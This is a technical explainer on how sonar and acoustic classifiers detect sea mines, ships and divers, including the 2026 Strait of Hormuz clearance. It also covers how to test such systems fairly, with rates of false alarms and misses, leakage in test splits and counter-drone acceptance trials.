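Mine hunting finds mines individually, so it needs a classifier to tell them from harmless objects. Minesweeping doesn't need one because it sets off mines without first locating each one, for example by imitating a ship's magnetic field. An expert in PBS's *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines in latest push* compares hunting to pulling up single weeds and sweeping to mowing the grass.

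A mine hunt begins with a vehicle surveying the area in parallel tracks. Software or a person then detects contacts, which are spots that stand out from the surrounding seabed, and classifies each as mine-like or harmless. A mine-like contact may not be a mine, so a vehicle goes back with a sensor that gives a sharper picture over a shorter distance. An operator or diver identifies the object from that picture or by looking at it directly. If it is a mine, a diver or a remotely operated vehicle destroys it with an explosive charge.

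*Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the steps up to identification. A team from NATO's maritime research centre used two underwater vehicles off Portugal in September 2022. MUSCLE surveyed large areas with SAS and passed on the positions of possible mines. BIONDo, which two people can carry, then approached with an acoustic camera, a very high-frequency sonar with a range of no more than 15 metres.

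The second vehicle has to find the same object again. At its full range, BIONDo's camera covers a strip about 8 metres wide. Its navigation error can be as low as 0.04% of the distance travelled, which is 4 metres after 10 kilometres. (The paper's example of 4 metres after one kilometre would be an error of 0.4%.) The surveying vehicle's error adds to this, so the object may lie outside the camera's view. An operator who sees only bare sand can't tell whether the contact was a false alarm or the vehicle went to the wrong place.

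### How the software classifies contacts

The software for detecting and classifying contacts is a form of automatic target recognition (ATR), a general term for programs that find objects of military interest in sensor data. Todd, Rodriguez-Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Autonomy for UUV-Based Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, from a US Navy laboratory, describe a typical sequence:

1. Normalise. The software evens out brightness across the image and crops the blind strip and the poor-quality far edge.
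2. Detect. As when satellites search for ships, the software looks for spots brighter than their surroundings. This takes little computing power, but it picks out any concentrated bright echo, whatever its shape.
3. Extract features. For each contact, the software calculates numbers that describe the pattern of light and dark.
4. Classify. A model trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to decide whether the contact is of interest.

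Convolutional neural networks can combine several of these steps because they learn useful features directly from the images. NATO's centre built its own small networks and trained them on SAS images that MUSCLE had collected over about a decade. Dugelay and colleagues report that these networks could also work with images from other sonars.

A later version described by Pailhas and colleagues estimates image quality and the object's shape as well as whether it is a mine. Discarding contacts from poor images removed about 20% of false alarms but led to slightly more missed mines. The shape estimate was less dependable, and was correct for 64% of the Mantas, mines shaped like a flattened cone, and 48% of the wedge-shaped Rockans. An operator should therefore not reject a contact just because the software reports the wrong shape.

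### Why mines and rocks get mixed up

Rocks, tyres and barrels produce a bright echo with a shadow, as mines do, so no brightness threshold will remove them without removing mines too. Their outlines may differ from a mine's, but the difference is visible only in a sharp image.

Sand ripples can hide mines because each crest casts a small shadow, and a mine's shadow can disappear among them. Dugelay and colleagues mapped how likely their software was to miss a mine during a 2018 exercise, and the ripple fields showed up as bands of higher risk. Surveying along the ridges instead of across them reduces the shadows.

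A mine's shadow gets shorter as the mine sinks into the seabed. If the half-metre mine in the example above sinks until only 10 centimetres protrude, its shadow shrinks from 4.4 metres to about 0.8, and if it is completely buried it casts none. Low-frequency sound penetrates sediment and can return an echo from a buried mine, which is why NATO's centre was building a low-frequency SAS.

A cylinder two metres long is a broad target from the side but may look like a small rock from the end. A second pass at right angles can therefore reveal a mine that the software rejected on the first. Some mines have a shape that scatters sound away from the sonar. This weakens the echo, but the mine still blocks sound and so casts a shadow.

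Training data are also scarce. Femiani explains that high-resolution sonar images are particularly expensive to collect and label. Todd and colleagues had so few examples of their target objects that their classifier was not yet reliable. Developers can add simulated images. They can also retrain a network on images from a new area, which is the purpose of the US Navy's Project AMMO.

### Results at sea and in harbours

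Pailhas and colleagues tested a program that searches the whole sonar image with eight neural networks instead of first picking out bright spots. It gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5, compared with 28% for the older detector. The vehicle's processor couldn't run it in real time alongside the other sonar software, so the team ran it after the mission, too late for the vehicle to use the results to decide where to go next.

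In *Operational Assessment of Side-Scan Sonar Data Applied to Naval Mine Detection*, Caricchio, Mendonca and colleagues (2025) trained a network on real images from a test area that resembled a harbour. The network found 83% of the mines with a precision of 93%. For every 100 mines in the images, it raised about 83 correct alarms and 6 false ones. A real harbour would have far fewer mines. If the same images had contained a single mine and the network had still raised the 6 false alarms, its precision would have been about 12%.

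The assessment also found that the best images came from high-frequency sonar at medium range, in calm seas and at low speed, so a crew working in rough water should expect worse results. Caricchio and colleagues think neural networks are unlikely to fully replace human operators in the short to medium term, and propose using the networks to filter the data.

Where a navy has an older image of the same seabed, it can limit its search to what has changed. Steiniger, Schröder and Stoppe (2022), in *Reducing the false alarm rate of a simple sidescan sonar change detection*, lined up two side-scan images, subtracted one from the other and marked the differences. To filter the results, they compared a simple rule, which kept a contact if its image had distinct bright and dark areas, with a neural network trained to recognise objects.

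The team ran its most realistic test in a harbour in Bremerhaven, Germany, where it moved one object between surveys. Comparing the surveys produced 664 false alarms. The simple filter left 414, and the best network left 176, 57.5% fewer than the filter. Many of the remaining false alarms had the same combination of highlight and shadow as a real object, and the network gave them scores close to 0.5. In a test with nothing added to the seabed, the simple filter cut false alarms from 122 to 41, and the networks cut them to between 4 and 6.

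The networks could not recover objects that the first step had missed. The first step missed objects in several tests because the two images didn't line up well or the objects were small. In one test, the simple filter raised fewer false alarms than the networks but also threw out every real object. A vendor's claim to have reduced false alarms is therefore incomplete without the number of objects missed.

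| Study | Seabed | Data | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pailhas and colleagues | Atlantic coast of Portugal | SAS, 2022 | 56% (older detector: 28%) | No count given |
| Caricchio and colleagues | Test area resembling a harbour | Side-scan | 83% | 7% of all alarms |
| Steiniger and colleagues | Harbour in Bremerhaven | Two side-scan surveys | Some objects missed | 176 (simple filter: 414) |
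| Todd and colleagues | Silt and mud with rocks, 10 metres deep | SAS, 2021–2022 | No rate given | No count given |

To plan a clearance, a commander needs the number of false alarms per square kilometre, which none of these figures provides. The 176 false alarms in Bremerhaven would be about 18 per square kilometre if the images covered 10 square kilometres, but 1,760 if they covered 0.1 square kilometres. A buyer should ask for the rate per square kilometre on a seabed like the one the system will search, measured at the same threshold as the detection rate.

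### The arithmetic of clearance

Suppose a team has to clear 10 square kilometres, and the software reports 20 false contacts per square kilometre. If inspecting each contact takes 30 minutes, the team would spend 100 hours on 200 harmless objects. A 57.5% reduction in false contacts, like the one in Bremerhaven, would leave 85 and save 57.5 hours.

Reducing false contacts does not make the area safer, because the software can still miss mines. Suppose the area also contains five mines and the software detects each with a probability of 90%. If the misses are independent, the chance of detecting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This leaves a 41% chance that at least one mine remains after the team has checked every contact. A 95% chance of finding all five would require a detection rate of about 99%. At the 56% rate measured off Portugal, the chance of finding all five is about 6%.

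The later steps can miss mines too. If the closer look correctly identifies 95% of the mines that the software detects, the chance of finding all five falls from 59% to 46%.

A second survey would raise the detection rate from 90% to 99% if its errors were independent of the first survey's, but a mine buried during the first survey is probably still buried during the second. If the second survey misses half the mines that the first one missed, the combined detection rate is 95%, and the chance of finding all five mines is 77%. Changing the sonar angle or frequency for the second survey makes it less likely that both surveys miss the same mine.

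A survey that finds no mines makes it less likely that a lane contains one. If there was a 50% chance that the lane contained one mine, and a survey that detects 90% of mines finds none, the chance falls to about 9%, which may still be too high for a loaded tanker.

### What an underwater vehicle decides alone

Radio barely works under water, so a submerged vehicle communicates by sound, which carries little data. At 2,000 bits a second, a message with a contact's position, label and score would take a fraction of a second to send, a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the contact about 16 seconds, and a full sonar image of 2,000 by 4,000 pixels almost nine hours. The vehicle can surface and use radio, but this interrupts the survey.

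Traditionally, the crew recovered the vehicle, copied its data, had people examine the images, and sent it out again to inspect the contacts. Todd and colleagues programmed their vehicle to turn back for a second look by itself. In a bay on the north-western Atlantic coast, it was searching in tracks 600 metres long and 60 metres apart when its software detected a long object, a category that includes cables and pipelines. The vehicle left its planned route to follow the object, found a smaller one beside it, and circled the smaller one to record a sharper image from all sides. It then went to an exit point to pass the images to an operator. In other missions, it could save its position and resume the search after each inspection.

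This demonstration showed that the parts worked together, but it did not measure how often the vehicle turned back for a rock or passed a real target without stopping.

A second look at a contact takes time and battery power. If circling each contact takes 10 minutes, inspecting the 200 false contacts in the earlier example would take 33 hours. A higher threshold that left 40 contacts would reduce this to under seven hours, but some mines might score below that threshold. The vehicle should therefore record the contacts it skips so people can examine them after the mission.

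*Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions Using Forward-Looking Sonar Data* (2022) describes another way to trigger a second look. Forward-looking sonar covers less ground than side-scan but gives finer detail. The software divides the seabed into a grid and combines nearby detections in a probability map to filter out false positives. A convincing detection makes the vehicle manoeuvre around the object to image it again. The developers tested this in simulation and on data from earlier exercises. However, the map can't filter out a rock that looks like a mine in every image.

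The vehicle also selects which detections to report. A mine may appear in several overlapping images at slightly different positions, because the vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts. Without correction, the operator would see one mine as several. In an example from Dugelay and colleagues, software merges 13 detections into 6 contacts, of which 4 are real targets and 2 are false alarms. If the acceptance threshold is too high, the vehicle will not report a mine with a low score. A later section uses an experiment with sonar operators to examine how well people check the contacts they receive.

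The NATO software can produce a residual-risk map to help a commander decide when to stop searching. For each square of seabed, it estimates the probability that the ATR would have missed a mine there, based on distance, image quality and seabed texture. If one pass over ripples has a 60% chance of detecting a mine and a second at a better angle has a 90% chance, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, provided the errors are independent. The commander could let the vehicle stop once every square is below an agreed limit, and mark any squares that stay above it as areas to avoid.

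The map doesn't estimate whether a mine is there. It also depends on reference data, so it will overestimate the chance of detecting mines that are harder to detect than those in the data. Even with a good map, a vehicle may have to stop because its battery is low.

### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked it in late February 2026. In March, US officials estimated that there were about a dozen, according to CBS News' *Amid Iran talks, Strait of Hormuz dotted with about a dozen Iranian*. The models they named were the Maham 3, a moored mine, and the Maham 7, a seabed mine whose shape scatters sonar.

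The head of the US Navy told Congress in May that mine clearance is "tedious and slow" and relies heavily on intelligence to narrow the search (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for ‘uncontested environment’ to clear mines*). Good intelligence helps a classifier because mines then make up a larger share of the objects in the area searched.

*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that gives the best description of the operation. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could approach in inflatable boats and attach an explosive charge, or a robotic vehicle could destroy it. The teams worked for four months, mostly at night.

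In late August, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), announced that his forces had cleared the mines from the international shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump had already claimed that all mines were gone from the strait's international waters. In *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, a report for the shipping news site gCaptain, Schuler (2026) points out that Cooper's claim covered only the lanes. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which warns merchant ships of dangers, said at the time that drifting or uncharted mines might still be in or near the lanes.

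| Claim | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mine seen in May | A Pakistani survey vessel | The only confirmed sighting in the Financial Times account |
| At least 10 mines identified by May | Unnamed US officials | No independent confirmation |
| About 80 mines laid | International Maritime Organization, June | An estimate, far above the later US count |
| 11 mines among more than 200 mine-like objects | Unnamed US officials, August | No independent confirmation |
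| Shipping lanes clear | CENTCOM, from August | No published survey data |
| Tankers hit by mines | Iran, from August | Unconfirmed, and CENTCOM has disputed some of the claims |

The May figure comes from CBS News' *U.S. intel assessment says military identified at least 10 mines*. In *Demining operations chart course for Strait of Hormuz opening*, Harding (2026) quotes experts who thought it "highly likely" that the US had cleared between 10 and 100 mines in 48 hours that month. If the August count is right, estimates above the bottom of that range were far too high.

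Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026) gives the count of 11 and adds that only a few of the mines were properly deployed. At most about 5.5% of the mine-like objects, or roughly 1 in 18, were therefore mines. This percentage can't be treated as the precision of the ATR because officials have not explained how an object got onto the list, and intelligence analysts, sonar operators and software may all have added to it. Three days earlier, Axios' *Trump* (2026) had reported that underwater drones had located more than 100 suspected mines, without explaining how that number relates to the 200.

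As in the invented example, 200 closer looks at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours, but the operation took more than four months. The sources do not include a breakdown of that time, but small teams working at night in a war zone clearly need longer than the calculation allows.

Safe passages are some evidence that the routes are clear. By the end of November, CENTCOM said that more than 4,000 merchant ships had passed through under US protection. If none hit a mine, the rule of three from the threshold section puts the risk below about 1 in 1,300 per passage, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the passages are independent and use the same water. Mines set to detonate only after a certain number of ships have passed break the first assumption. The second is doubtful because much of the traffic in August used a southern channel near Oman instead of the central lanes.

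A clearance also goes out of date, because new mines can be laid afterwards. *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that US forces hit two launchers on 30 August as Iranian troops prepared to fire rockets carrying mines. *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026) describes US attacks on two uncrewed mine-laying boats, on 29 November and 3 December. Iran claimed on 4 December that three tankers had hit mines since the previous evening, but nobody had independently confirmed this. Comparing new sonar images with those from the summer could show whether anything has appeared on the seabed since.

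The public record contains almost nothing about how the software performed. OKDIARIO's *Confirmado* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not confirmed which vehicles it used, and names the Navy's MK 18 Kingfish underwater vehicle as one possibility. The Pentagon has also not published the area surveyed, the detection rate, the number of false contacts per square kilometre, or how many objects the software labelled and people later rejected. Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed, according to Kazianis (2026) in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, and that number would not show how many the search missed.

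## Recognising vessels and divers from underwater sound

Navies and harbour guards also use sonar to find moving targets such as ships, submarines and divers. Passive sonar picks up sound with hydrophones (underwater microphones). Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and records the echo, as the mine-hunting sonars in the previous section do.

Passive sonar detects only sound that the target makes. It suits ships, because running engines and propellers are loud, and it does not reveal that anyone is listening. According to *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025), active sonar can compare each echo with the pulse it sent, and it can also detect silent objects. It therefore suits divers, who make little noise. It also measures the object's distance, which a single hydrophone cannot do directly, but others can hear its pulses.

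### What a ship sounds like

A ship's engines, pumps and generators produce steady tones, mostly at low frequencies. Water flowing past the hull adds broadband noise, a hiss spread over many frequencies. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025) notes that this hiss shifts between middle and high frequencies as the ship's speed changes.

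The propeller adds a rhythm at its blade rate, which is the number of blades multiplied by the number of turns per second. A four-bladed propeller at 120 turns a minute makes 2 turns a second, so its blade rate is 8 Hz, and there may be weaker tones at 16 and 24 Hz. A three-bladed propeller at 160 turns a minute also has a blade rate of 8 Hz, so blade rate alone does not identify a ship.

The propeller also makes the hiss louder and quieter eight times a second. To measure this, software selects a frequency band of the hiss, tracks its loudness and calculates how often it rises and falls. The result is a DEMON spectrum (from "detection of envelope modulation on noise"), which would have a peak at 8 Hz here. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) describes a neural network that classifies ships from such spectra.

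### From sound to spectrogram

Many classifiers use a spectrogram instead, like those that recognise drones by micro-Doppler. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) cut their recordings into five-second clips with 20,000 samples a second. In one version, they divided each clip into overlapping windows of 512 samples, about 26 milliseconds each, and calculated the strength of each frequency in every window. Each window became one column of the spectrogram, giving about 390 columns per clip. They shrank the spectrogram to 256 by 256 pixels and gave it to a network already trained on ordinary photographs. After further training on ship sounds, the network returned a score for each of five classes: tug, tanker, cargo ship, passenger ship and background.

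Such short windows cannot separate tones less than about 39 Hz apart, so the 8 Hz blade rate does not appear as a separate line. It can still appear as a flicker, since each beat spans about six columns of the final picture. Longer windows would separate the low tones but blur the flicker.

Switching to the Mel scale, which gives low frequencies more room, raised the accuracy of Hashemi and colleagues' three networks by three to four percentage points. If a recording reaches 8 kHz, the lowest 1 kHz fills about 35% of a Mel spectrogram and 12.5% of an ordinary one. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues, 2025) states that the most useful information for telling ship types apart lies between 50 Hz and 1 kHz.

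### How distance weakens the signal

Whether a hydrophone can pick up a ship depends on this sum, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = source level − spreading loss − noise level + array gain

The source level is the ship's loudness at a standard distance of one metre. Array gain is the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio from combining several hydrophones, and ten of them add about 10 decibels if the noise at each is independent. When sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres.

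Suppose the source level is 150 decibels, the noise level is 90 and the array gain is 10. At 1 kilometre the signal-to-noise ratio is 150 − 60 − 90 + 10, or 10 decibels. At 10 kilometres it is 150 − 80 − 90 + 10, or −10 decibels. Increasing the distance tenfold lowers the ratio by 20 decibels, so the signal goes from ten times as strong as the noise to a tenth as strong.

When sound spreads freely, its level falls by 20 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance. In shallow water the surface and the seabed confine the sound, so the loss can be closer to 10 decibels. With active sonar the sound spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so free spreading reduces the echo by 40 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance. This is one reason why sonars for detecting divers have a short range.

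### Common causes of error

Hashemi and colleagues tried to predict which recordings of ships within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone their network would misclassify. Distance alone barely helped, but the ship's length and speed were much more useful. Longer tugs and tankers were harder to classify, while longer cargo and passenger ships were easier.

A ship at an unusual speed sounds different from the recordings used to train a classifier. If the ship in the example slows from 120 to 75 turns a minute, its blade rate drops from 8 to 5 Hz. Slow ships are also rare in some training data. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a collection that leaves out close passes with an average speed below 3 knots. A classifier trained on it would have few examples of ships loitering over a cable, behaviour that a coast guard would particularly want to recognise.

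The tones and rhythms of nearby ships overlap in recordings. Hashemi and colleagues left out recordings with two or more ships within 2 kilometres, so their accuracy figures do not apply to busy harbours. Cao and colleagues include 929 hours of such recordings. Their "single-ship" clips may also contain noise from other ships, since the label is based only on ships within 2 kilometres. Under spherical spreading, a ship 5 kilometres away sounds as loud as one at 1 kilometre if its source level is 14 decibels higher.

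Seawater changes a ship's sound as it travels. Kessel and Hollett (2006), in *Underwater Intruder Detection Sonar for Harbour Protection*, explain that seawater forms layers of different temperature and salinity, in which sound travels at different speeds. The layers bend the sound up or down, so it is strong at some depths and weak at others. These layers can change from day to day and from season to season. Reflections from the surface and the seabed also strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. *UA-Bench* (2026) notes that real recordings mix the ship's own sound with these effects, and that researchers cannot vary one independently of the other. A classifier may therefore learn a pattern specific to one place or season instead of to the ship.

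Whales also produce low tones, and a classifier trained only on ships will classify those tones as ships. A background class or an "unknown" label can help if the developers have tested it on animal sounds.

### Public recordings and current results

Cao and colleagues list these public collections:

| Collection | Year | Hours | Labels | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | 2016 | 2.8 | 11 vessel types | Vigo, Spain |
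| DeepShip | 2021 | 47 | 4 vessel types | Western Canada |
| QiandaoEar22 | 2024 | 31 | 20 targets | Qiandao Lake, China |
| Oceanship | 2024 | 121 | 15 vessel types | Western Canada |
| IARA | 2025 | 130 | 34 vessel types | Santos Basin, Brazil |
| UniqueShip | 2026 | 3,437 | 11 vessel types | Western Canada |
| ONCship | 2026 | 4,521 | 22 vessel types | Western Canada |

The four Canadian collections all use hydrophones belonging to Ocean Networks Canada, an observatory run by the University of Victoria. The waters and many of the ships may be the same, so good results on several of these collections are weaker evidence than they seem. The ship labels come from AIS, so a vessel that doesn't broadcast gets no label even if it is clearly audible.

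Cao and colleagues report best accuracies of 69% on DeepShip and 76% on ShipsEar when no ship appears in both the training and test data. Adding ONCship recordings to the training data raised the DeepShip score from 68.1% to 69.4%, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Hashemi and colleagues' best network was right 67% of the time on their own recordings and most often confused cargo ships with tankers.

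More recordings of the same ships improve accuracy only a little. In Hashemi's tests, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by about 1. If each doubling of ships kept adding the same amount, raising accuracy from 67% to 80% would take about 40 times as many ships. A buyer comparing products should ask how many different ships the developers recorded, as well as how many hours of audio.

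### When the same ship is in training and test

Many published scores are much higher. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) scored 99.1% on ShipsEar with a small network, using a ready-made split into training and test clips. They could not determine which recording each clip came from, so they treat the score with caution. Another team, which kept all clips from each recording in the same set, scored 64% to 70%, but it also used different methods.

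Test scores can be misleading when developers cut recordings into clips before dividing them into training and test sets. A ten-minute recording of a tug gives 120 five-second clips. If developers randomly assign 80% of the clips to training, about 96% of the test clips come immediately before or after a training clip. The classifier can then score well by recognising a rattling pump or that day's background noise, without learning what tugs have in common.

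Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect by training the same type of network on two versions of each collection. Ships could appear in both the training and test sets in the first version, but each ship appeared in only one of the two sets in the second.

| Collection | Random division of | Ships shared | No ships shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | Whole recordings | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | One-second clips | 89% | 42% |
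| UniqueShip | Five-second clips | 83% | 67% |

The DeepShip result shows that keeping each recording entirely within the training or test set is not enough, because the network can still recognise a ship from another recording. Soti and colleagues divided DeepShip by recording and reached an F1 score of 0.72. That is close to the 0.70 that Hashemi's network scored when the two sets shared ships, and well above the 0.56 it scored when they did not. The drop on VTUAD, an earlier Canadian collection, probably has a second cause. The version used has only 5 tankers and 9 passenger ships, so separating the sets by ship leaves very few of either type for training.

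Soti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95%. Their network correctly classified 99% of the training clips but only 62% of the held-out ones. The original publication left out several details, so they could not determine the cause of the gap. Such omissions are common. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier studies had disclosed how they divided their recordings.

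*Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026) argues that classifiers do more than memorise recordings. When the researchers shuffled the ship-type labels, accuracy fell to 23% on DeepShip, about chance for four types, and to 45% on ShipsEar. This supports the argument only if all the clips from one recording received the same shuffled label, because only then should a classifier that mainly recognised recordings have kept a high score. The conclusion is still plausible, because Hashemi's 59% on unfamiliar ships is also far better than guessing, but it does not justify scores above 90%.

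How recordings should be divided between training and testing depends on how the classifier will be used. Hummel and colleagues trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones, in which almost 60% of the samples came from ships absent from the training data. One standard network scored 54%. Dividing recordings by date resembles conditions at a port where the same ferries return every day. For detecting an unfamiliar vessel, the relevant score is the one on new ships.

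Cao and colleagues trained a network to tell 50 ships apart by their underwater sound, using passes at least six hours apart. Its first answer was right 53% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and the right ship was among its top five answers about 70% of the time. All 50 ships were in the training data, so the network would have identified any other ship as one of the 50. A mismatch between the network's answer and the identity a ship is broadcasting could be a reason to point a camera at the ship, but the network is too unreliable to prove that the identity is false.

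### Submarines

Very little information about recognising submarines is public. None of the 24 labels in ONCship's original data is for submarines, and "military" vessels account for only 0.3% of the labelled clips. A submerged submarine cannot broadcast AIS, so if one had passed a hydrophone with no other vessel nearby, the ONCship method would have labelled the recording "no ship".

Submarines are also designed to be quiet, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes. If sound spreads spherically, making a vessel 20 decibels quieter cuts the distance at which it can be heard to a tenth. The US defence research agency DARPA funded UniqueShip, so the military is interested in this kind of classifier. But an accuracy of 67% on tugs, tankers and ferries cannot be used to estimate how often software would miss a submarine or mistake something else for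 one.

### Divers in a harbour

Harbour guards mostly use active sonar to detect divers. The systems that Kessel and Hollett surveyed for NATO's undersea research centre send a pulse about once or twice a second. An echo from 800 metres takes just over a second to return. On the screen, a diver appears as a small, flickering blob. The blob does not show the diver's shape, because a beam one degree wide covers almost 9 metres at a distance of 500 metres.

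The operator relies on movement and bubbles to recognise a diver. Ordinary breathing equipment leaves a trail of regularly spaced bubble clouds. Kessel and Hollett say that without an obvious trail, the sonar picture is not sharp enough for a conclusive classification. Closed-circuit equipment largely removes the trail because it recycles the diver's breath. Fish and seals can also produce persistent tracks, but an experienced operator can usually recognise them by how they move. Random false alarms are brief and do not form a track.

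A real diver's track often breaks into pieces that can look like random false alarms. Bubbles in a small boat's wake can hide a diver completely for a time. Kessel and Hollett expected false alarms from animals to cause little trouble, but their trials were too small to measure error rates. NORBIT, which makes diver-detection systems, says in its *DDS case study 2021* (2021) that passing vessels, large sea mammals and schools of fish make tracking particularly difficult.

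In the NATO demonstrations, the sonars detected divers with ordinary breathing equipment at 300 to 800 metres, and the range could change by a few hundred metres from one day to the next. Sonardyne claims a range of up to 900 metres on its product page, *Sentinel diver detection sonar*, but doesn't give the conditions. A diver moving at half a metre a second covers 900 metres in 30 minutes and 300 metres in 10, so a harbour should plan its response for the shorter time.

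Higher-resolution sonar can distinguish targets by shape as well as movement, but over shorter distances. In *Automated detection and tracking of marine mammals*, Hastie, Wu and colleagues tracked seals with a high-frequency sonar on the seabed of a Scottish channel with strong tides, aiming to develop a method for monitoring seals around tidal turbines. The sonar produced images out to about 60 metres. Observers on a boat confirmed that it had detected 65 seals and 96 other targets, mostly turbulence and debris such as seaweed. The classifier recognised all the seals but also labelled about 8% of the other targets as seals. None of the targets was a diver. If the classifier mislabelled divers at the same rate, a guard who ignored everything labelled "seal" would miss about 1 diver in 12, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

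The US Navy also uses trained dolphins. They find swimmers by echolocation, alert their handlers and can attach a marker to the swimmer, according to *How is sound used to monitor and defend harbors?* on DOSITS, an educational website about underwater sound.

A confirmed diver may still be a tourist or a boat owner working on a hull. Kessel and Hollett recommend underwater nets hung from floating booms, where practical. Nets keep out people who have strayed into the area, so forcing a way through one is evidence of intent, which sonar cannot provide. Where a complete barrier would block shipping, a partial one can leave a narrow gap to be monitored by sonar.

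## Testing a classifier and keeping it up to date

In 2023, several manufacturers claimed that their equipment detected 90% or 95% of drones. Geert De Cubber, who heads the robotics unit at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, called these claims "worthless" because there was no standard way to test them, Janes (2023) reported. He and his partners in COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project, have since developed a test method, which the European standards body CEN published in October 2024 as *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024).

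Buyers can't look up how each product performed. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes the method but reports that the performance data are too sensitive to share. It also notes that results from earlier police trials don't transfer easily to other environments. A buyer therefore needs an acceptance test, a trial to decide whether the system is good enough to pay for.

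### The steps of an acceptance test

The buyer starts by defining the objects and the site. For the power station in the earlier examples, the definition might cover quadcopters weighing 250 grams or more, within three kilometres, by day and night. The buyer should also decide whether an alarm about a police drone counts as correct. COURAGEOUS offers ten standard scenarios, including a prison, a stadium and a maritime border, and users can add their own.

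Next, the buyer collects examples of threats and of confusers, which are objects that the classifier could mistake for threats. The power station needs examples of gulls, balloons and helicopters, and a mine-hunting team needs examples of rocks and barrels. Somebody has to confirm what each object was. In the COURAGEOUS trials, GPS loggers on the drones recorded their true paths, and the testers compared these with the tracks that each system reported. A track that matches no logger may be a bird, or it may be a drone from outside the trial that the system detected correctly. An observer with a good camera can often tell which.

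The buyer then holds back whole sites and object types from the developers, because a classifier can score well by recognising material it has already encountered, as the ship recordings in the previous section showed. If the developers trained it at three airports on five drone models, the test should use a fourth airport and include other models.

Live trials come next, with the software version and threshold fixed beforehand. Otherwise the vendor could lower the threshold for the flights and raise it for the quiet hours. COURAGEOUS held trials at Athens airport, a Belgian military base and a Spanish test centre. Most flights followed programmed paths, which testers can repeat for every product. Police pilots also made "blind" free flights to imitate more erratic movement. A buyer should add whole days without test flights, since an operator who knows a drone is coming will watch the screen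 more closely than usual.

The final report should give both false alarms per day and misses, measured at the same threshold. For a seabed survey, it should give false alarms per square kilometre instead. The report should also break down the misses by distance and object type. For example, if a system misses 30 of 300 flights, its overall miss rate is 10%, but if 27 of those misses came from the 150 flights beyond one kilometre, the rate is 18% at long range and 2% at short range.

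### Scores that count seconds

The COURAGEOUS method measures whether a system detects a drone, how quickly it does so, and how completely and continuously it tracks the drone. Suppose a drone spends 60 seconds in the test area. The system detects it after 20 seconds, loses it at 50 seconds, and splits the track in two in between. The detection delay is 20 seconds. Track completeness, the share of the time with at least one track on the drone, is 50%. The continuity figure is 2, because the operator saw two objects instead of one.

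The method also counts correct and false results by duration, which can make a system look better than it would to a guard, who has to respond to every alarm. Suppose a system tracks one drone correctly for 300 seconds, and 100 gulls each cause a 3-second false alarm. Precision is 50% by duration, because correct and false tracks each total 300 seconds, but only about 1% (1 in 101) by number of alarms. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms as well as their duration.

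The testers convert each measurement to a score between 0 and 1, then combine the scores using weights that the user chooses. An overall score makes products easier to compare, but a system with excellent tracking could score well despite an unacceptable number of false alarms. It is safer to set a minimum score for each important measurement before looking at the total.

### The rule of three

A test without any errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

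(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three used in earlier sections. A system that errs 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no mistakes in 300 trials, so a tester who sees none can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%.

The rule applies only when there are no errors at all. The table shows how the upper limit rises when there are some.

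| Errors in 300 independent trials | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Misses and false alarms need separate trials, because drone flights test only for misses. The tester can apply the same rule to false alarms by counting days instead of flights. If a system raises no false alarms in 10 days, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a day, or about one every three days.

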